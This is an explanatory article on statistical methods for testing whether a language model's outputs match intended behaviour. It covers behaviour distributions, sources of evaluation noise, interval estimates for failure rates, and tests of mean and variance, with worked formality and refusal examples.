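# Statistical tests of whether a model's outputs match intended behaviour

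## Turning intended behaviour into something a sample can test

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Its developers usually intend it to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with a crime or answering customers in a formal tone. Statistical tests of behaviour are methods for judging, from a limited number of outputs, whether a model behaves as intended. They are useful to a company that updates a model it has already approved, a regulator that has certified one, and anyone who relies on a model to produce outputs in fixed proportions.

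Most of the methods come from ordinary statistics and are decades old, but evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

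### Behaviour as a distribution

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same reply.

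In practice, a model sampled at temperature 0 often gives different replies to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 replies at temperature 0 to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers traced the differences to the load on the server. The number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that it didn't depend on the load, all 1,000 replies were identical.

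A single output is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts and ran each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the responses to the same prompt were not all classified the same way, as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

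An evaluator can describe this variation using four terms. The *prompt population* is the set of prompts about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, together with how often each occurs. A *generation* is one output sampled from the model in response to one prompt. A *score function* B is the rule, classifier, human or second model that turns a generation into a number. If X is a prompt drawn at random from the population and M(X) is a generation sampled from the model M, the score B(X, M(X)) is a random number, and its distribution is the model's *behaviour distribution*, P. The notation follows *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to audit models that change after approval.

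P depends on the settings as well as the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of an imagined model answering true/false questions. At temperature 1, its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so its mean score is 2/3. At temperature 0, it always gives whichever answer was more probable at temperature 1, and its mean score rises to 3/4. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier results is therefore measuring a different behaviour distribution, possibly one that no user will encounter.

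The prompt population needs the same care. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a larger, unseen population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because a claim about the wider universe has to account for chance in which questions were selected. Existing benchmarks often don't fit the assumption of random draws. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they examined used any random sampling to choose their items.

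### An example: three distributions with the same mean

Suppose a developer scores a customer-service model on formality, from 0 for slang to 1 for contract language. The developer intends the scores to be symmetric around 0.8, with a single peak there and little spread. Model A uses contract language in 80% of generations and slang in the other 20%. Model B scores close to 0.816 in 98% of generations and uses slang in the other 2%.

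| | Intended scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | symmetric around 0.8 | 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | around 0.816 (standard deviation 0.05) on 98%, 0 on 2% |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.4 | about 0.125 |
| Skewness | 0 | −1.5 | about −5.2 |
| Modes | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The *mean* is the average score. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the scores. Model A's variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4, eight times the intended one. *Skewness* is the third central moment (the average cubed difference from the mean) divided by the cubed standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the long tail is on the low side. A *mode* is a local peak in the distribution. Both models have an unintended mode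 at 0, but Model B's is so small that a modest sample may miss it.

The three models have the same mean. Yet Model A never produces an answer with the intended formality, while Model B nearly always does but goes badly wrong on one generation in fifty.

### Where the randomness comes from

The choice of prompts is one source of noise, even for a model that always answers a given prompt in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true/false questions right. If the first model would get half the questions in the population right, its score on a random draw of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. This noise disappears only when the evaluator cares about just the questions in the test, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

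Outputs from a single prompt also vary, which adds variance within prompts to the variance between them. The obvious cause is sampling at a temperature above 0, but hardware can also have a surprisingly large effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests handled together). In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these set-ups. The variation disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. For agents, which take actions as well as write text, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for a machine-learning conference, identifies randomness in the environment as another source of variance.

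Scoring adds its own errors. Larsen had two language models judge the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models in the study. The verdict changed for 32% of the prompts under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Across the two models that both judges labelled, the judges agreed 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge's labels may also be inconsistent. Another model, Qwen 2.5, seemed to change its decision on 81 prompts at temperature 0, but the judge alone caused the apparent change on at least 9 of them.

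The remaining source of variation is the training run. A developer who trains a model twice by the same recipe gets two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports results from ten models of one billion parameters, trained with different initial weights and data orders. The resulting variation in scores closely tracked the variation among the last saved copies from a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order), so developers who cannot afford to train a large model repeatedly may be able to estimate this variation from one run. They need to account for it when testing whether a training method reliably produces the intended behaviour, but not when testing whether one finished model is fit for release.

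### What to compare the model with

The *reference* is what the evaluator compares P with. If it is a distribution, we call it Q. There are four kinds of reference, and each leads to its own *null hypothesis* (H₀), the claim that the evaluator keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if that claim were true.

When the reference is a stated target distribution, Q is known exactly and H₀ is P = Q. *Failure to Mix* (2025) begins with the simplest case, an output that should be "1" with a given probability p and "0" otherwise. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions and collected 1,000 numbers for each. When every number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed the test on all 15 distributions. In a more practical test, Zhao, Du and Wang told models to write multiple-choice medical questions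 with the correct answer placed equally often at A, B, C and D, and found a strong bias towards certain positions.

Human answers are harder to use as a reference. H₀ is again P = Q, but Q is unknown. The evaluator has only a sample of people, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. People also disagree on the same question. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) criticises nearly all existing evaluations for measuring only the variation across test items and ignoring the variation in model or human responses to each item. A single human answer per prompt cannot reveal that variation. Published baselines often give only an average human score, which can only support a test of the mean.

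If the reference is an approved earlier model, the evaluator can sample both models on the same prompts, as often as the budget allows. Requiring their output distributions, P and Q, to be equal is usually too strict, because almost any update changes something. The evaluator can instead fix a *tolerance* ε in advance, the largest acceptable difference, and test H₀: D(P, Q) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the two distributions.

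A limit, such as "at most 1% failures", constrains only one feature of P. If f is the share of generations that fail, H₀ is f ≤ 0.01 and the alternative is f > 0.01. The result depends on what the score function counts as a failure. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully with 5.9% of the harmful requests and partly with another 10.9%. Its failure rate is therefore 5.9% if only full compliance counts as failure and 16.8% if partial compliance also counts, so it would meet a 10% limit only under the first definition. An evaluator can also take f ≥ 0.01 as H₀, in which case the model is presumed to be at or over the limit until the data show otherwise.

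In the formality example, if slang counts as a failure, Model A fails 20% of the time and Model B 2%, so both exceed a 1% limit. Both models also differ from the intended distribution, but both satisfy the hypothesis that the mean is 0.8.

### Deciding from a sample

Those statements depend on the true distributions, which an evaluator never sees. *Sampling error* is the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises because the estimate comes from a sample. Its typical size is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For the mean of n independent scores with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n. Model A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so with 100 generations, each from a different random prompt, the standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04. The evaluator needs four times as many generations to halve it.

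A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval for a mean is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a sample from Model A with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4 gives roughly 0.72 to 0.88. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals computed this way contain the true mean. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) complains that AI companies often draw error bars of just one standard error, which readers take for near certainty even though they contain the true value only about 68% of the time. He also warns that the 1.96 rule is unreliable for samples of fewer than about 30.

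The *p-value* is the probability, if H₀ is true, of getting data at least as far from H₀ as the observed data. Suppose an evaluator tests the 1% limit with 100 independent generations and finds 4 failures. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time produces 4 or more failures in 1.8% of such samples, so the p-value is 0.018. By convention, many evaluators reject H₀ when the p-value is below 0.05; Zhao and colleagues used 0.01. A p-value above the threshold means only that there is insufficient evidence to reject H₀, as *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a similar study of random numbers from models, puts it.

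A test can reject a true H₀, which is a *false alarm*, or miss a real difference. The threshold caps the false alarm rate. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when one exists, and no choice of threshold guarantees that it is adequate. With 100 generations and a threshold of 0.05, the evaluator needs at least 4 failures to reject the 1% limit, since 3 would give a p-value of 0.08. Model A, which fails 20% of the time, will almost certainly produce at least 4. Model B fails at twice the limit, but the test detects this only about 14% of the time. With 1,000 generations, the power against Model B rises to about 85%.

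## Comparing the mean

The mean is the simplest feature of a behaviour distribution to compare with a reference. When every score is 0 or 1, the mean is the share of generations that score 1, so tests of failure rates are tests of a mean.

### Standard errors and the two basic tests

Suppose an evaluator scores n independent generations, each from a different random prompt, and the true variance of the scores is σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root, σ/√n, is the standard error. The evaluator doesn't know σ, so they substitute the sample standard deviation S, where S² is the sum of squared distances from the sample mean divided by n − 1. Dividing by n would make S² slightly too small on average, because scores lie closer to their own mean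 than to the true one.

For 100 generations in the formality example, the standard error is 0.005 for the intended distribution, about 0.0125 for Model B, and 0.04 for Model A.

To test whether the true mean equals an intended value μ₀, the evaluator computes

T = (sample mean − μ₀) / (S/√n).

If the true mean is μ₀ and n is large, T roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator rejects H₀ at the 0.05 threshold when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens exactly when the usual 95% interval excludes μ₀. How strongly a given gap between the observed and intended means counts against H₀ depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose 100 generations have a mean formality of 0.83, against an intended 0.8. If their standard deviation is 0.05, T is 6 and the p-value is about two in a billion. If every score is 0 or 1, as with Model A, the standard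 deviation is about 0.38, T is about 0.8 and the p-value is 0.43.

When the reference is itself a sample, such as human answers or generations from an approved model, both means vary by chance. For independent samples 1 and 2, the variances of the two means add, so the standard error of their difference is

√(S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂).

The test divides the observed difference by its standard error. With 100 generations each from Models A and B, the standard error is √(0.04² + 0.0125²), or about 0.042. Extra generations reduce it most when they come from the model whose scores vary more. Here that is Model A, which accounts for almost all of the standard error, so sampling 10,000 generations from Model B instead of 100 would only reduce it to 0.040.

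Evaluators can easily forget the second term when the reference is a published average. If 50 people produced a human baseline and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the baseline has a standard error of 0.057. An evaluator who treats this baseline as exact when comparing Model A with it uses a standard error of 0.04 instead of the correct 0.069. Both formulas also assume independence, so they need changing when several generations share a prompt (which requires clustered standard errors) or both models answer the same prompts (which requires a paired comparison).

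None of this helps distinguish the three formality distributions, because all of them have a true mean of 0.8. A million generations would shrink the standard errors to 0.00005, 0.0004 and 0.000125, and the three sample means would fall closer to 0.8. A correctly calibrated test would still reject H₀ in only 5% of samples, and every rejection would be a false positive.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

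The 1.96 in these tests comes from the *central limit theorem* (CLT). If scores are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, the distribution of their mean approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. This is why the same formula works for formality scores, refusals and exam marks. Because the theorem describes only the limit, it gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good, and more skewed scores need a larger sample.

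Model B's scores are badly skewed because 2% of its generations score 0. About 13% of samples of 100 contain none of these generations. In those samples, the mean is about 0.816 with a standard error of 0.005, so T is around 3.3 and the evaluator will usually conclude that the true mean is above 0.8. Model B then looks slightly too formal, although its actual fault is occasional slang, which these samples missed. Mostly because of such samples, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 13%.

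The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when the failure rate is near 0 or 1. If a model fails k times in n generations, the estimated failure rate is f̂ = k/n and the usual standard error is √(f̂(1 − f̂)/n). With 0 failures in 30 generations, both are 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, which would imply that the model never fails. But a model that fails 2% of the time produces no failures in 55% of such samples, so the 95% interval contains its true rate only about 45% of the time. With one, two or three failures in 30, the interval's lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

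### Three better intervals for a rate

The trouble begins when the evaluator puts the estimated rate into the standard error. Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, avoids this by asking which true rates f are compatible with the data, and using each candidate's own standard error to decide. It keeps every f for which

|f̂ − f| ≤ z√(f(1 − f)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality in f:

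(n + z²)f² − (2nf̂ + z²)f + nf̂² ≤ 0.

The two roots are the limits of the interval:

[f̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n)√(4nf̂(1 − f̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval's centre is now f̂ pulled towards one half, and the z² under the root keeps the width above zero. With 0 failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For n = 30 that is 3.84/33.84, or about 11.4%.

Wilson's method still uses a normal approximation, though a better one. The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 0.025, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With 0 failures in 30, the upper limit solves (1 − f)³⁰ = 0.025, which gives f = 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or about 11.6%. No rate meets the condition for the lower limit, so it is set at 0. The interval contains the true rate at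 least 95% of the time for every f and n. It is usually wider than necessary, because a count can only take whole values and the probabilities rarely equal exactly 0.025.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts with a distribution of beliefs about f, the *prior*, and updates it with the data. A common choice is a uniform prior, in which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The probability of a particular sequence with k failures is f^k(1 − f)^(n − k). Multiplying this by the uniform prior leaves its shape unchanged, and rescaling it to a total probability of 1 gives the *posterior*, a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The middle 95% of the posterior is a *credible interval*, often called the Beta-Bernoulli interval. Given the prior, f has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals the same way.

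With 0 failures in 30, the posterior is Beta(1, 31), and its middle 95% runs from 0.08% to 11.2%. This interval excludes a failure rate of 0 only because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the posterior; the data provide no evidence against 0. An evaluator can instead report the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior, which runs from 0 to 9.2%.

| 95% interval | 0 failures in 30 | 1 failure in 30 | 4 failures in 100 |
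|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (CLT) | 0 to 0 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| Wilson | 0 to 11.4% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 11.6% | 0.1% to 17.2% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.1% to 11.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The choice of method can change the verdict. In the earlier exact calculation, four failures in 100 generations were enough to reject a 1% limit. The last three intervals lead to the same result because they all lie above 1%, but the usual interval includes 1%, so the model would pass. Even the best of these intervals is wide, and showing that failures are very rare requires far more than 30 clean outputs.

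### How much the choice matters in practice

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using the usual interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are common. One mathematics benchmark in the paper has 15 questions and a tool-use benchmark has 20, and on both, the usual intervals for some models had zero width or extended beyond the range of possible scores.

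Their main evidence is a simulation in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 in all. They then measured each kind of interval's *coverage*, the proportion of data sets for which it contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5%, and it did worse in smaller samples. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their stated levels at all four sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

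The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, the same prior the method assumes. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to have exactly 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the sample size grew. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so the match between prior and simulation does not explain its good performance.

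They also answer the objection that the CLT is fine when the sample is big enough. They agree, but point out that nobody can say in advance how big is enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. That seems right for a single rate, where Wilson's interval takes one line of code.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) agrees about the usual interval but differs on what should replace it. He simulated 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, weighted toward the extremes, and ran 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size.

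| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Usual (CLT) | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 items | 69.1% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 items | 80.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| 100 items | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Worst combination of rate and sample size | 16.6% | 90.8% | 81.0% |

Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals perform almost equally well on average, but the Beta-Bernoulli interval, which is Bayesian, does worse in the worst case. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time and the evaluator draws 10 generations. At least one failure occurs in 18% of samples, and a single failure is enough to raise the lower Beta-Bernoulli limit to 2.3%, above the true rate. Wilson's lower limit for the same data is 1.8%, so its interval still includes the true rate. Arawjo recommends Wilson for single rates. He also criticises Bowyer and colleagues' more elaborate Bayesian method for paired comparisons, which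 performed worse beyond about 125 items in his simulations.

One of his results is more favourable to the usual CLT interval. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results instead of simulated ones, the interval had 84.9% coverage at 15 items but 94.9% at 100. So a hundred items can be enough when the true rate is moderate, but not when a model fails 2% of the time, because the interval's coverage is then about 87%. The interval is least reliable for rates near 0, which are the rates that evaluators mostly hope to find when they test for harmful behaviour.

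Two common fixes don't solve the problem. One replaces 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t-distribution, such as 2.05 for 30 items. This makes no difference when there are no failures, because the standard error is still 0. The other fix, the *bootstrap*, draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means. If the data contain no failures, neither do the new samples, so the spread is also 0. In Arawjo's simulations, the basic bootstrap had a coverage of 69.4% for rates at 15 items, almost the same as the usual interval.

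For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, like formality, he recommends computing a t-interval on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of x/(1 − x)) and converting the limits back. This had 95.4% coverage at 15 items, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary t-interval.

Comparing two rates raises the same difficulty. Suppose an approved model fails 0 times in 30 and its update fails 3 times in 30, on different prompts. The usual standard error of the difference includes no uncertainty about the approved model's rate, because that rate's estimated variance is 0. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend drawing many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and examining the differences. Here the posteriors are Beta(1, 31) and Beta(4, 28), and the probability that the update has the higher failure rate is 94%. This figure depends on the uniform priors. Fisher's exact test, the classical method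 for such small tables, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two rates were equal. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals built from Fisher's test are too wide in small samples.

### Why one-standard-error bars mislead

The one-standard-error bars that many AI companies draw are especially misleading when readers take a gap between two of them as proof of a difference. Suppose two independent means have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. The means are then two standard errors apart, but the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as each mean's standard error, so T is 2/√2 = 1.41 and the p-value is 0.16. A chart can therefore show a clear gap between two models' bars even when the evidence for a difference is weak.

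Doubling the bars to make 95% intervals corrects this but makes the comparison slightly too strict. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that when two 95% bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so a difference can be significant even if the bars overlap a little. An evaluator comparing two models should report an interval for the difference itself.

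The same post also complains that Scale AI published means with an unexplained "±", and that Anthropic labelled its bars as bootstrapped without stating whether they showed standard errors or a confidence interval. The only report Arawjo found that drew 95% intervals was from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He suggests replacing hard-edged bars with shading that fades towards the ends, citing experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people drew more accurate conclusions from such plots. However, drawing an interval better does not correct a bad one. With 0 failures in 30, for example, one standard error and 1.96 standard errors are both 0.

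### An early test: asking for an 80/20 split

*Simple distribution approximation* (van der Weij, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one of the simplest comparisons of a mean with an intended value. Van der Weij asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer "A" or "B" and told them that they would receive the same request 100 times, independently, and that a stated percentage of the answers should be A. The model could not see its other answers, so for an 80/20 split it had to answer A with a probability of 0.8 on each request. Both models roughly matched the stated percentage across a range of percentages, and GPT-4 came closer.

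One hundred answers provide only a coarse check. If the true probability of A is 0.8, the standard error is 0.04, and the evaluator would accept anything from 73 to 87 As. A model whose true probability is 0.75 would fail this test only about 28% of the time. Van der Weij instead directly read the probabilities that the models assigned to A and B, which removes the sampling error for that prompt. These probabilities roughly followed the requested percentages, though plotting one against the other gave a slightly S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

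The result was fragile. When the prompt also gave the number of the request, neither model settled on a consistent strategy, although answering A to the first 80 requests and B to the rest would have scored perfectly. A reader who reran the code from *Simple distribution approximation* on davinci-002, a model without chat training, found that the model could not do the task with that prompt.

Later studies have been less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues cite coin-flip experiments from 2025 that found persistent deviations from the target probabilities. They consider 100 samples too few to judge how well a model reproduces a distribution. In *UnpredictaBench*, a benchmark of sampling from known distributions, no model scored above 40% on the standard measure, which uses samples of 100.

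When there are only two possible answers, the probability of A, p, determines the whole distribution of a single answer, including its variance, p(1 − p). A model that matches the intended mean therefore also matches the rest of that distribution.

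## Comparing the variance

Two models with the same mean score can behave very differently if one varies more than the other. Suppose the developer of the customer-service model considers any formality score below 0.7 too casual. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and the intended standard deviation of 0.05, 2.3% of generations fall below 0.7. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.1 and the mean stays the same, 16% do. Variance can also be too low. A model meant to simulate the range of opinion in a population fails if it gives nearly the same answer every time.

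### Variance within and between prompts

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, separates the variation within prompts from the variation between them by writing each score as a sum. One part is the mean score the model would get if it answered the same prompt endlessly, and the other is a random component. The random component averages zero on every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with the prompt's mean and the two variances add:

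Var(B) = Var_X(E[B | X]) + E_X(Var[B | X]).

This is the *law of total variance*. E[B | X] is the mean score on prompt X, so Var_X(E[B | X]) is the variance between prompts. Var[B | X] is the variance of the scores on prompt X, and its average over prompts is the variance within prompts. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts.

Splitting the variance into within-prompt and between-prompt parts matters most for pass/fail scores, because the mean determines their pooled variance. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so at a pass rate of p the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Suppose Model C has an 80% chance of passing each prompt, while Model D always passes 80% of prompts and always fails the rest. Both have a pooled variance of 0.16, but all of Model C's variance is within prompts and all of Model D's is between them.

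| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pooled variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance within prompts | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.16 |
| Two generations from the same prompt agree | 68% | 100% |

The 68% is 0.8² + 0.2², the chance that both generations pass or both fail. If a model passes a prompt with probability q, two generations disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance on that prompt. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the variance within prompts. A few prompts are enough to tell these two models apart, because Model C would produce ten matching pairs on ten prompts only 2% of the time.

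If passing means refusing a harmful request, someone who sends the same request to Model C ten times gets at least one harmful answer 89% of the time. Model D gives a harmful answer to one request in five every time and refuses the rest every time, so repeating a request doesn't help. Model D's developer can look for the prompts that fail, but Model C's failures aren't tied to particular prompts.

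Real models usually fall between these extremes. Wang found that the pass rates on individual benchmark questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, so half the total variance lies between questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the noise within questions and reduced the noise between them, but the total was similar.

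An evaluator needs at least two generations per prompt to estimate the variance within prompts and the variance between prompts separately. With K generations on each prompt, the average of the prompts' sample variances estimates the variance within prompts. The variance of the prompt averages is too large as an estimate of the variance between prompts, because each average still contains noise with 1/K of the within-prompt variance, which the evaluator has to subtract. With two generations per prompt from Model C, the within-prompt variance is 0.16 and the prompt averages have a variance of 0.08. Subtracting half of 0.16 from 0.08 gives a between-prompt variance of about 0.

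### How precisely a sample measures the variance

The sample variance S² is roughly an average of squared distances from the mean, so its standard error depends on how much those squared distances vary. A few extreme scores can make them vary enormously. *Excess kurtosis*, κ, measures this: it is the fourth central moment divided by σ⁴, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for distributions with heavier tails. For n independent scores,

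Var(S²) = σ⁴(2/(n − 1) + κ/n).

Dividing by σ⁴ and taking the square root gives the standard error as a fraction of the true variance. For 100 normally distributed scores, this is √(2/99), or about 14%. If κ is 6, it rises to √(2/99 + 6/100), or about 28%, and the evaluator needs about four times as many generations to bring it back to 14%. Model B, which uses slang in 2% of generations, has a κ of about 31.

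| Relative standard error of S² | Normal scores | κ = 6 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 generations | 26% | 52% | 105% |
| 100 generations | 14% | 28% | 58% |
| 1,000 generations | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The standard error understates the problem for Model B, because the 13% of samples of 100 that contain no slang have a standard deviation of about 0.05, the intended value.

The formula also explains why Wang warns against a common way to measure noise, which is to run a benchmark K times and take the variance of the K average scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. The variance of the five averages had a sampling variance about 500 times that of an estimate built from the variance on each question. The formula gives the variance of the five averages a relative standard error of √(2/4), or 71%. Scores that are 0 or 1 with equal probability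 have κ = −2, so the variance estimated from five answers to one question has a relative standard error of √(2/4 − 2/5), or 32%, and averaging over 100 questions reduces this to 3.2%. The ratio of the two sampling variances is therefore (71/3.2)², or about 500. The per-question estimate requires independent randomness on each question, so it cannot replace repeated training runs, where one seed affects all the answers.

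### Tests of equal variance

The chi-square test checks whether the variance equals an intended value σ₀², using the statistic (n − 1)S²/σ₀². If the scores are normal and H₀ is true, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 generations and an intended standard deviation of 0.05, the evaluator keeps H₀ when the sample standard deviation is between 0.043 and 0.057. The F test compares two samples using the ratio of their variances. With 100 generations from each model, it rejects equality when the larger variance is more than about 1.49 times the smaller.

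Both tests require normally distributed scores, even in large samples, because they calculate the standard error of the sample variance S² as though the excess kurtosis κ were 0. If κ is 6, the true standard error is about twice the assumed one, and a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% rejects a true H₀ about 33% of the time in large samples. With flat distributions, where κ is negative, the tests reject too rarely.

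Howard Levene's 1960 test avoids most of this trouble by comparing means, where the central limit theorem helps. It replaces each score with its absolute distance from the mean of its own sample, then compares the average distances. In 1974, Morton Brown and Alan Forsythe proposed measuring the distance from the median instead, which keeps the false alarm rate closer to its nominal level when the scores are skewed.

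However, the Brown-Forsythe test is less sensitive to rare extremes. Model B's standard deviation is 2.5 times the intended one, but its average distance from the median is only 1.4 times as large, because the standard deviation squares distances and so gives the slang much more weight. The test is also no use for pass/fail scores. If most generations pass, the median is 1, so each failure has a distance of 1 and each pass a distance of 0, and the test just compares failure rates.

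A bootstrap interval for the variance ratio is the middle 95% of the ratios computed from the redrawn samples. It does not assume a normal distribution but, as with rates, it fails when the original sample contains no slang. A permutation test shuffles the model labels and counts how often the shuffled data give a ratio at least as extreme as the observed one. It is exact when the two distributions are identical under H₀. If the means may differ, the evaluator should first subtract each sample's mean or median, which makes the test approximate. The test can still give extra false alarms when the two distributions have equal variances but different shapes.

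To compare how consistently two models respond to the same prompt, the evaluator can calculate each model's variance on each prompt and compare the models' averages, counting each prompt as one observation. For pass/fail scores with two generations per prompt, this means comparing how often each model's two generations receive different scores.

### Wording, generations and judges

A model's output varies with the wording of the prompt as well as with the randomness of generation, and evaluators can easily confuse the two. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates them by asking each question ten times in the same words with different seeds, then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature 0. It reports a standard deviation for each set. It leaves the standard deviation across seeds undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a value of zero would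 make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

With only one random generation per wording, the effect of wording cannot be separated from the randomness of generation. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variance in correctness among test items, altered versions of each prompt, and runs. They treat their figure for prompt alterations as an upper bound because it also includes variance from random generation.

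Each source's share of the variance depends on which score is used. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality and the quantity of the models' output in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*.

| Share of variance | Quality | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Repeated generations from one model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

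Differences between repeated generations account for eight times as much of the variance in quantity as differences between prompts do. If an evaluator runs two prompts once each and sees a difference in quantity, it is probably due to chance.

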